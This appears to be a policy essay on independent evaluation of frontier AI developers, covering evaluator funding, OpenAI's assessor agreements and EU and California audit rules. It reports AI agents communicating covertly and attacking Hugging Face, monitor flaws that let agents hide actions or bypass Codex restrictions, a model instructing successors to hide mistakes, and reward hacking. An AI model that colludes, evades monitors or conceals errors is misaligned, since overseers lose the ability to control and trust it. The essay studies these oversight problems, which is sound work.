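A better defence would be that few organisations have enough people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six at Anthropic are more than 12 per cent of its workforce. Sending six people to each of the four developers in METR's pilot would take 24, or about half of its staff. Even six may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Accenture can probably recruit and train evaluators faster than a small non-profit can.

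Despite the shortage, readers need not rely on Accenture alone. Faculty could run many tests while METR, or another evaluator without commercial ties, repeated a sample and checked which results Faculty had left out. If Faculty ran 200 tests, repeating 20 would take a tenth of the work and might reveal that Faculty's judgements were consistently too mild.

The choice of Accenture is also in tension with the criteria Anthropic itself published in October. Clubic reports that under these criteria, evaluators should own no shares in Anthropic and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might pass because a large consulting firm can survive the loss of one partner, while a small evaluator with one big contract could not, even if it had never sold a Claude subscription. The dependence criterion therefore guards against an evaluator needing Anthropic to survive, but it may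 not guard against an evaluator earning more by keeping Anthropic happy.

### Four ways to pay evaluators

Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators until a better system exists, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. The main options differ in who can withdraw funding after an unwelcome report.

| Who pays | Example | Who could cut off the money |
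|---|---|---|
| The developer | Accenture at Anthropic | The company under evaluation |
| Philanthropists | METR | The donors |
| A pooled fund | None yet | The contributors, unless the law makes them pay |
| A government | Britain's AISI | Ministers or the legislature |

Having the developer pay the evaluator is the quickest funding arrangement to set up, and the developer can afford it. It also gives the evaluator the most reason to fear publishing bad news. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview (2026) whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

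METR is the main test of whether philanthropy can replace the developers' money. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and on 14 August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, though donors may pay these out over several years. METR plans to spend the money on work including risk assessments, incident investigations and studies of how AI speeds up its own development. The $71 million is about a third of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in an average year.

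METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing corporate money does not fully answer this concern, because an evaluator might hesitate to embarrass a friend or a donor who has money in the company. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong such ties are, whereas Accenture could measure and publish its revenue from Claude. METR could reduce the concern by disclosing its major donors' holdings in AI companies and keeping staff with close personal ties to Anthropic off the embedded team.

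Unpaid work does not guarantee an evaluator control over the final text either. Under an unpaid agreement, METR recently assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR had to approve the final version.

A pooled fund would separate payment from the choice of evaluator. Suppose five developers each pay $40 million a year into a fund, and an independent board decides who evaluates whom. If one developer withdraws after a bad report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, but the board can still pay the evaluator. If that developer had hired the evaluator directly, it could have ended the contract. This works only if the developers do not control the board, since all five might prefer lenient evaluators. Anthropic proposed pooled or public funding in its Advanced AI Framework in June, according to The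 Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

A government can pay an evaluator without needing a developer's business, and it can compel developers to contribute. But it can also cut the budget or pressure the evaluator for political reasons, and the American government currently prefers to leave much of this work to the companies. Andrew Freedman of Fathom wants governments to license evaluators, because those that rely on the big developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep them happy. Licensing would let a government exclude careless evaluators, but a licensed firm could still depend on developers' fees unless the law also changed who chooses and pays evaluators.

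## OpenAI and its outside assessors after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, OpenAI promised outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. In November, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations can see more of OpenAI's internal work than evaluators who test a model shortly before release, but much less than an employee can. In early December, Apollo complained that OpenAI was not giving it even the access they had agreed on.

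### The attack and METR's investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the agents ran code on the platform's production servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July and described the attack as a possible "warning shot" about losing control of AI.

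OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one, Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They had two days on site at first and returned twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depended on OpenAI for each invitation.

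To read all the agents' messages and files in six days, each of the three would have had to get through about eight a minute for eight hours a day. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that researchers lack good methods for working out what a group of cooperating agents is trying to do.

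METR still concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. This fits earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions their finding that models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for as this stage progresses.

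METR's conclusion about motive is tentative. It rests on a short investigation that relied heavily on AI agents, and Anthropic later found that it had trusted Claude's written reasoning too much when judging what the model believed during Anthropic's own incidents. But if METR is right, securing the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason to attack, and OpenAI would also have to examine what its training rewards.

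From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also each had a researcher on a separate review of the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes two of the flaws. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The other might have let agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, bypass security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

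The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, including the version in use during the attack. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two assessors could not independently disclose what had been redacted. METR now has better terms at Anthropic, where it can say when it considers a redaction excessive.

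### Altman's pledge and the three dismissals

On 12 September, in response to a promise by Amodei, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI said that outside groups could assess its models during training as well as before launch. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access.

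Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why these negotiations were needed when Altman had already made a public commitment. Nobody had a good answer, according to the statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi.

Balesni left OpenAI that same week, one of three safety researchers the company dismissed in October. All three were closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. Another of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. The three say that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise.

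Both accounts could be true, since the researchers could have broken a rule and still be right about the promise. It is unclear what they shared, whether OpenAI had allowed it, or whether their role in the investigation influenced the decision. Their closeness to METR does not favor either account, because people who work with outside evaluators have more opportunities both to share too much and to embarrass their employer.

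Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. An engineer who knows about a fault in a monitor may stay silent after seeing three colleagues who worked with outsiders lose their jobs, even if OpenAI would welcome the conversation.

### The four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced the agreements around the time California sued the company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord on AI but, according to thezvi, did not mention Altman's pledge.

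OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors have different tasks and terms. The table below compares them, based on OpenAI's statements, the assessors' announcements and press reports.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | What do a model's internals reveal during training, and how can OpenAI correct faults? |
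| Duration | Four months, six people | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Not reported |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, their chains of thought, selected tests and transcripts, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
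| Staff contact | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Some, according to OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Publication | Two reports, subject to redaction | Findings, subject to redaction | One report, subject to redaction, with nothing on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
| Main audience | The public and OpenAI | Presumably the public and OpenAI | The public and OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers |

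In the first assessment, METR can set its own priorities, decide what to search for and design its own experiments, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR proposed in October. METR had also asked to study internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as its example. If California is right that there were 80 such incidents, a study of one training run may reveal little about most of them. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement on another, broader review of the monitoring system, but have not yet settled its scope.

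Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the fullest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

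If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce first raises the issue with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives or the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which sits above OpenAI's management and receives the complete, unredacted report.

The public will see less than the committee, because Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it has access to at least one. If OpenAI's tests for deception worked well on a released model but missed half the cases in a more capable internal one, Transluce could tell the committee about the failure but could publish only the favourable result. This restriction is serious because the danger that METR studied in its pilot at four developers arises in internal use.

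### Apollo's terms

Apollo studies whether AI models scheme, that is, pursue their own aims while hiding them from their developers. There is some reason to suspect this of OpenAI's models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its successors to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users.

OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four claims to test.

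1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.
2. Demanding tests, including attempts to provoke the behaviour, do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo plans one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. The third claim is the hardest to establish, since a search may find no attempt only because the model hid it well. Apollo therefore needs to resolve the fourth claim before it can have much confidence in the third.

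Apollo can examine relevant code and data, reinforcement learning transcripts that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and checkpoints that it can query. These materials are especially useful for checking the first claim. If a model received more reward when it concealed an error, Apollo could see the error, the concealment and the reward together. It could then query earlier and later checkpoints to find out whether the behaviour had become more common.

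OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. When Apollo publishes a report, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because OpenAI dislikes a finding. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them.

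This is a clear improvement on the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, which required its written approval and did not limit its grounds for refusal. The new rule is still hard to enforce, because an embarrassing finding about training will often depend on details that are also trade secrets. A request to remove those details could be meant to protect the secrets, to avoid embarrassment, or both.

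Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff follow stricter rules. Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it can propose others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Formal conversations must be on record. Apollo works on OpenAI's equipment.

Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee told it in an approved conversation only if OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

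Such a rule helps keep an evaluator from publishing false claims, since an employee may misremember something or know only part of the story. An attestation also makes it awkward for the company to deny the fact later. The rule's weakness is that OpenAI decides which facts to confirm.

### One finding under these rules

Suppose a faulty reward gave agents extra points for two weeks when they deleted error messages before the monitor could read them. This would contradict the first of the four claims. Suppose also that a researcher at OpenAI noticed the fault and is willing to tell Apollo about it. What the public learns would depend on circumstances unrelated to how serious the fault is.

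| Circumstances | What Apollo can do | What readers would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher is approved, and Apollo finds the faulty reward in the training records | Publish the finding; OpenAI can ask it to remove the code and transcripts | Training rewarded agents for hiding errors, and some of the evidence is missing |
| The records are unclear, but OpenAI attests to the fault | Publish the finding with the attestation | The same fact, confirmed by OpenAI |
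| The records are unclear, and OpenAI declines to attest | Report the refusal and how it limits the conclusion | Apollo could not settle a question about training, but not what the researcher said |
| OpenAI has not approved the researcher | Involve OpenAI before discussing the matter | Perhaps nothing, if the researcher decides not to go ahead |
| The reward was part of a training run that Apollo is not assessing | Ask for more access, and otherwise list the question as one it could not assess | At most, that Apollo could not examine that run |

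The researcher's tip would be valuable even if Apollo could never quote it. Apollo could spend months on the training records without looking at those two weeks, but with the tip it would know where to search. Access to staff and access to records are therefore much more useful together than separately.

A refusal to attest is harder to interpret. OpenAI might decline because the statement is damaging, or because its records do not show whether the statement is true. Readers could judge a refusal better if Apollo published how often OpenAI refused. One refusal in 20 requests would invite questions about that request, while ten in 20 would suggest that the whole procedure was not working.

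The rule about unapproved employees is probably the most harmful of the three. Under it, OpenAI learns that somebody wants to talk, and possibly who, before Apollo knows what the person has to say. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and that it has a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. That would help an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but not a nervous employee who wants to raise a problem without the company's knowledge. An independent person who could receive tips and pass them on without the employee's name would reduce this problem, though OpenAI might fear losing control of confidential information.

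### Is this the access of an employee?

Transluce, one of the four assessors, writes that its access goes beyond what outside evaluators have generally had but is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to walk back quietly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes both Korbak and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objects to the assessors' limited contacts and narrow scope.

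Von Arx complains that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an engineer wrote on Slack that a monitor had crashed again overnight, the safety documents that OpenAI gives Transluce might never mention it. Von Arx also says that only two of the assessors seem to be really allowed to speak to staff. This matters because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

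OpenAI has understandable reasons to keep outsiders off its Slack. Channels may contain personal matters, customers' information and plans useful to a rival, and some evaluators work for several developers. But these reasons justify withholding some channels more easily than withholding all of them. OpenAI could, for instance, open only the channels in which staff discuss training, monitoring and incidents.

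The assessors also have narrow tasks. thezvi observes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, Apollo may find out whether a monitor can detect a scheming model, but nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI turned that monitor on every time it had promised to. Transluce's next assessment may come a little closer to an audit, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results influence decisions to release a model.

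The assessors' time is also limited, though less so for Apollo than for Transluce. Apollo's six people have about 500 working days between them over four months, compared with at most 18 in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. That is enough for serious research. Transluce has only six weeks, including the year-end holidays. In both cases, OpenAI could start training a new model the day after the assessors leave, and their conclusions might not apply to it.

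An employee's access is an imperfect standard, since few employees of a large company can see everything. A researcher who works on monitoring might have no access to the training data, but can usually ask a colleague, read old discussions and follow up a surprising answer the same afternoon. METR seems to have had this in mind in October, when it proposed that outside researchers should ideally have the access of an employee "studying similar questions", including training code and simulation tools. OpenAI's terms fall short of even that more modest standard. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer, although it also excludes some material.

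OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila says the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and to share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who is responsible for this work at OpenAI, argues that assessors already have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, which were chosen because they matter most for checking safety claims.

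Transluce plans to describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, but the industry has not agreed on what embedded evaluators should see. The lack of agreement makes it harder to say what good terms would look like. It does not explain why OpenAI gave less access than it had promised, because Altman compared the promised access to an employee's, and OpenAI knows what its own employees can see.

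The argument that access will deepen is more convincing. A short pilot lets both sides discover practical problems, such as how long OpenAI takes to review a request, before they agree on something larger. OpenAI and Transluce intend to start a second assessment in early 2027, though they have not finalised the details. It should last about eight weeks, cover more models and give Transluce a closer look at the alignment tests. If OpenAI also lifted the ban on publishing results about internal models, that would be good evidence that the first terms were a beginning.

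Mother Jones is more critical, arguing that an investigation cannot be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but the assessors themselves describe this control in their announcements. They can still reach honest conclusions under such terms, although OpenAI influenced which questions they could ask.

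### Goodfire as supplier and assessor

Goodfire's role differs from those of the other three. It works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will use Goodfire's platform at OpenAI to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

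This is close to what a tool supplier does for a customer, and thezvi compares it to contract work. The work may well be useful. If Goodfire notices during training that a model has begun to represent its overseers as obstacles, OpenAI could change the training before the behaviour becomes established. An evaluator who saw only the finished model could report the problem but not prevent it.

Treating Goodfire's findings as an independent assessment of OpenAI's models would be a problem. If Goodfire used its platform to find a fault, helped OpenAI correct it, and then reported that the model was much improved, it would be assessing its own repair. The report would also advertise Goodfire's platform, which would give the company a reason to present the result favorably even if nobody at OpenAI asked it to.

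If OpenAI trained a model until Goodfire's platform no longer raised an alarm, the fault might be gone, or the model might have developed a form of it that the platform cannot detect. Goodfire could not reliably tell which had happened using the same tool. Another assessor would have to test the model by a different method, for example by giving it opportunities to deceive and watching what it does.

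The Information reported that OpenAI had considered paying more than 5 billion dollars for Goodfire and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways, according to thezvi. The refusal is some evidence of independence, since Goodfire's owners gave up a great deal of money. But Goodfire may hope for another approach, from OpenAI or a rival, and a very critical report could make a later sale to OpenAI less likely.

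Apollo and Transluce also make tools. Apollo offers Watcher, and Transluce has developed Docent, software for analysing how AI agents behave. The conflict seems smaller in their case because they have separate questions to answer and have promised reports that include the limits of their work. But the same concern would apply if OpenAI became a large customer for either tool.

Dividing the work would avoid most of the trouble. Goodfire could, as a supplier, help OpenAI find and correct faults, and Apollo, METR or Transluce could judge whether the corrections worked. Goodfire's publications would then be useful research, and nobody would have to rely on them as assurance. It would also help if OpenAI and Goodfire disclosed any payments between them and any further talks about a purchase.

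### The dispute over Apollo's scope

The first public conflict came less than three weeks after the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). That part is a reinforcement learning run.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give Apollo at the start. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not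 specify which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate.

Both men may be describing the same access. OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages, and the first could reasonably start with one large training run. Meinke complains that OpenAI treats this run as the whole assessment. The agreement limits Apollo to particular claims, models and periods, so it can be read narrowly. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell where the limit is.

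The difference matters because Apollo cannot answer all four questions from one training run. It could use the run to study what training rewarded, test the resulting checkpoints for subversion, and examine how readable the model's reasoning was. But it would need records of internal use to learn whether models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them for their work.

Even the claim about training would remain largely unresolved. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that OpenAI's training taught a model to subvert its controls, and that this is equally likely to have happened in any of five parts of the training. If Apollo examines one part thoroughly enough to catch any such problem and finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 17 per cent. The largest run may well be the riskiest. If it accounted for half of the risk, finding nothing there would lower the chance to 11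 per cent, which is more useful but still not very reassuring.

METR is also studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, apparently the same one. The two can compare their results, and one may find what the other missed. But the overlap also means that both could miss a fault in an earlier or smaller run.

Nightingale concluded in a memo that Apollo had too little access to verify the claims it was supposed to check, and said Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Outside experts consulted by the news site TechCrunch had similar doubts. An inconclusive report would embarrass OpenAI, but it would be more honest than a reassuring one based on a single run. Apollo negotiated terms that let it publish such a report, describing the limits of its work and naming the questions it could not assess.

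Meinke's post is also an example of that openness. It came with most of the four-month pilot still ahead, so OpenAI could add records of internal use or a second training run without extending the pilot. An evaluator who depended on OpenAI for income might have waited until the final report, when it would have been too late to ask for either. The talks were still going on in early December, and Apollo had not set a date for its final report.

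## Laws and the White House accord on information and audits

Apollo and OpenAI can disagree about the scope of an assessment because only their private agreement defines it. Public rules could settle some of these questions in advance. The European Union requires developers to share information with companies that build on their models, and its code of practice calls for outside evaluators of the riskiest models. California has set rules for AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one, while Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies made legally unenforceable promises about outside auditors.

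### What a developer must tell companies that use its model

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and the systems built on them. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the developer's main duty towards companies like the maker of the medical summariser. The developer must write documentation for firms that intend to build the model into their own systems, keep it up to date and make it available to them. The documentation must give these firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

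The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents. They include:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the rules on acceptable use, the licence and the release date
- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training and test data, and how the developer selected them

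Test results are not on this list. The developer must record them in separate technical documentation, which it gives to the authorities on request. The notes company would therefore learn how long a patient record the model can read, but perhaps not how often the model drops an allergy from a long one. The company could argue that a good understanding of a model's limitations includes knowing about such a weakness. The argument seems sound, but the developer initially decides how much detail to give, and the Act lets it protect trade secrets.

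Article 53 also sets no notice period for changes. A developer would probably comply if it updated the documentation at the same time as it released a new version on Monday morning, even though the clinic's first patients that day would get summaries from a model the notes company had never tested.

Developers of free and open-source models do not have to supply this documentation if they publish the weights and information on the models' architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm.

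### When the European duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems are stricter but start later. An amending law, usually called the Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* give the new dates.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation for models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
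| Documentation for older models | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

The Commission also has until August 2027 to publish its final guidelines on which systems are high-risk. If it uses all of that time, the duties will begin about four months later for companies with a listed use. That is very little time for a company that first learns from the guidelines that it has to negotiate new contracts with its suppliers.

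### Written agreements with suppliers

The company that puts a high-risk system on the market is responsible for its compliance but needs help from its suppliers. The European Commission's *Article 25* therefore requires it to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. The requirement covers the model's developer and, in most cases, the seller of a guardrail. The Omnibus added AI models to the text by name, so a developer would struggle to argue that the rule applies only to tools.

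The article does not specify what the agreement should contain. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) proposes what a supplier might have to share for each duty that applies to high-risk systems. The examples in the last column apply his proposals to the summariser.

| Duty for the high-risk system | What the supplier might share | Example |
|---|---|---|
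| Manage risks | Known risks, measures against them, scope of the tests | The model sometimes mixes up two patients in one file |
| Ensure accuracy and security | Average performance, causes of decline, vulnerabilities | Omissions become more common in records over 20 pages |
| Keep logs | Whether the supplier stores logs, and access to them if a risk is suspected | A record of which model version wrote a summary |
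| Monitor the system after sale | New risks, updates, patches | A new version arrives next month |
| Report serious incidents | Incidents in other products that use the same model | Another company's summaries left out the same drug |

Such agreements are necessary, for example, because a company that reaches a model over the internet typically has no access to the developer's logs, which it may need to find out why a summary was wrong. The Act also makes the company investigate a serious incident and cooperate with the authorities, but Schnurr finds no separate duty on suppliers to help with the investigation. They have to help only as far as the rule on written agreements requires.

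Schnurr argues that a company's request to a supplier is legitimate only if the company needs the answer to fulfil a specific duty, and that it can ask for more when the supplier's product has a larger influence on the system's risks. At a minimum, the supplier has to provide relevant information that the company can't reasonably obtain on its own.

This minimum would help the notes company more with updates than with omitted allergies. The company can measure omissions itself by comparing a few hundred summaries with the original notes, so the developer might tell it to run that test. But testing would not reveal that the developer plans to replace the model in three weeks. The company also does not know to ask about updates, so Schnurr recommends that suppliers send such information without waiting for a request.

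Some information, such as how a new jailbreak works, is too sensitive to send to thousands of customers. Schnurr suggests the developer could instead give the details to an authority or a trusted third party, which would check them and keep them confidential. An evaluator could do this well, for example by confirming to the notes company that the jailbreak no longer works on the current version, without revealing how it worked. Article 25 gives no separate legal basis for either route, but the companies could write the third-party check into their contract. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts.

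### Long chains of suppliers

Many integrators have no contract with the developer. If the notes company buys access to the model from a cloud provider, its agreement is with the cloud provider, and the developer may not know that the summariser exists. AI agents make contracts harder to arrange, because an agent may call a search engine or another outside service that was not known before it started working, and nobody could sign an agreement with every such service beforehand.

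Schnurr compares two ways to share information. Every supplier could deal directly with the maker of the high-risk system, which the wording of Article 25 seems to favour. Alternatively, information could pass between contract partners, from the developer to the cloud provider and then to the notes company. He prefers the second option because companies would deal only with partners they already know, although the Act says little about what a developer would then owe the cloud provider.

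He is probably right about ordinary documentation, but passing on urgent warnings this way could be slow. Suppose each firm takes five working days to review a warning before forwarding it. If a cloud provider and one other intermediary sit between the developer and the notes company, the three reviews would delay the warning by three weeks. A clinic would want to hear directly from the developer about faults that could injure patients, even if everything else went through the chain.

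### Open-source tools and other exceptions

The duty to sign an agreement does not apply to suppliers who release tools, services or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who publishes a small filter could not negotiate with every company that downloads it. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages such developers to publish model cards and data sheets, standard descriptions of a model or data set.

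The exception depends on the licence, not the price. Schnurr notes that many web services are free to use but not open-source, so they would not qualify. General-purpose models don't qualify either, whatever their licence. A company that downloads an open-weight model for a high-risk system therefore still needs an agreement with the model's developer, which may be difficult if the developer doesn't know who uses the model.

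The agreement requirement could apply to some guardrails and not others. If the notes company pays an independent seller to filter its summaries, the seller has to sign an agreement, but nobody has to sign one if the company downloads a small open-source classifier. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a filter such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which only classifies text but accepts any written policy and comes from a general-purpose model. A company that chooses the free filter saves money but may lose its right to help, so it would have to do more of its own testing.

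Suppliers can also try to exclude high-risk uses. Suppose a clinic starts using the summariser to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the clinic would become responsible for the system as if the clinic had built it. The notes company would have to help with technical documentation, known failures and access for testing, forms of help that the Omnibus spelled out. But it would owe the clinic none of this help if it had clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

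The rule on written agreements has no such exclusion. Schnurr wants to let suppliers rule out high-risk uses there too, unless they know about such a use and have accepted it. Otherwise, he argues, duties meant for a few dangerous uses would spread to every digital service. He also fears that suppliers who find the duties too uncertain will refuse to serve high-risk customers, which he says would do the most harm in areas such as medical treatment.

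However, the exclusion he proposes could have the same result. If the three developers that held most of the business market all wrote it into their terms, a company with a high-risk medical product would have few models to choose from. Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and others supported his paper, although they are not responsible for its content. Microsoft sells AI services to other companies and would benefit from narrower duties. This does not make the argument wrong, but regulators should also hear from small medical software companies.

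### When the European code calls for outside evaluators

The duties above concern information the developer already has. For models with systemic risk, the EU also wants somebody outside the company to test them. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how a developer can show that it complies with the Act. Signing is voluntary. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

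Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and adequate security. They should get enough access for the task, which can include the model's chain of thought, other raw outputs and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get computing power, engineering help and relevant information about the model. The code gives at least 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. METR's 15 days with o3 and the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular typically gets would both fall short of this.

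The code also forbids signatories from storing or analysing evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. OpenAI offers this protection too, but not for every new model.

A signatory can go without outside evaluators in two cases.

- **The model is similarly safe or safer than one that has already passed a full assessment.** The signatory has to show that the new model does no better on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, and that it knows of no other difference that would increase the risk.
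- **It cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It has to start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 working days. If nobody suitable comes forward, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Both exceptions are sensible, but they depend on how the developer applies them. A short set of benchmarks may not reveal new behaviour, such as the frequent cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could also become common. A developer that offered poor terms, such as a veto over publication, might find no evaluator willing to accept them and then cite its failed search to claim the exception.

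The AI Office can guard against this because signatories must explain in a report on each model how they chose evaluators or why they used none. They must also include any available reports from the evaluators. The public may see only a summary of the developer's report, so for many details it relies on the AI Office to read the full report carefully.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about outside checks on AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. CIO Dive notes that companies could already seek independent tests of their AI systems. The new laws mainly cover who may carry out such checks and under what rules.

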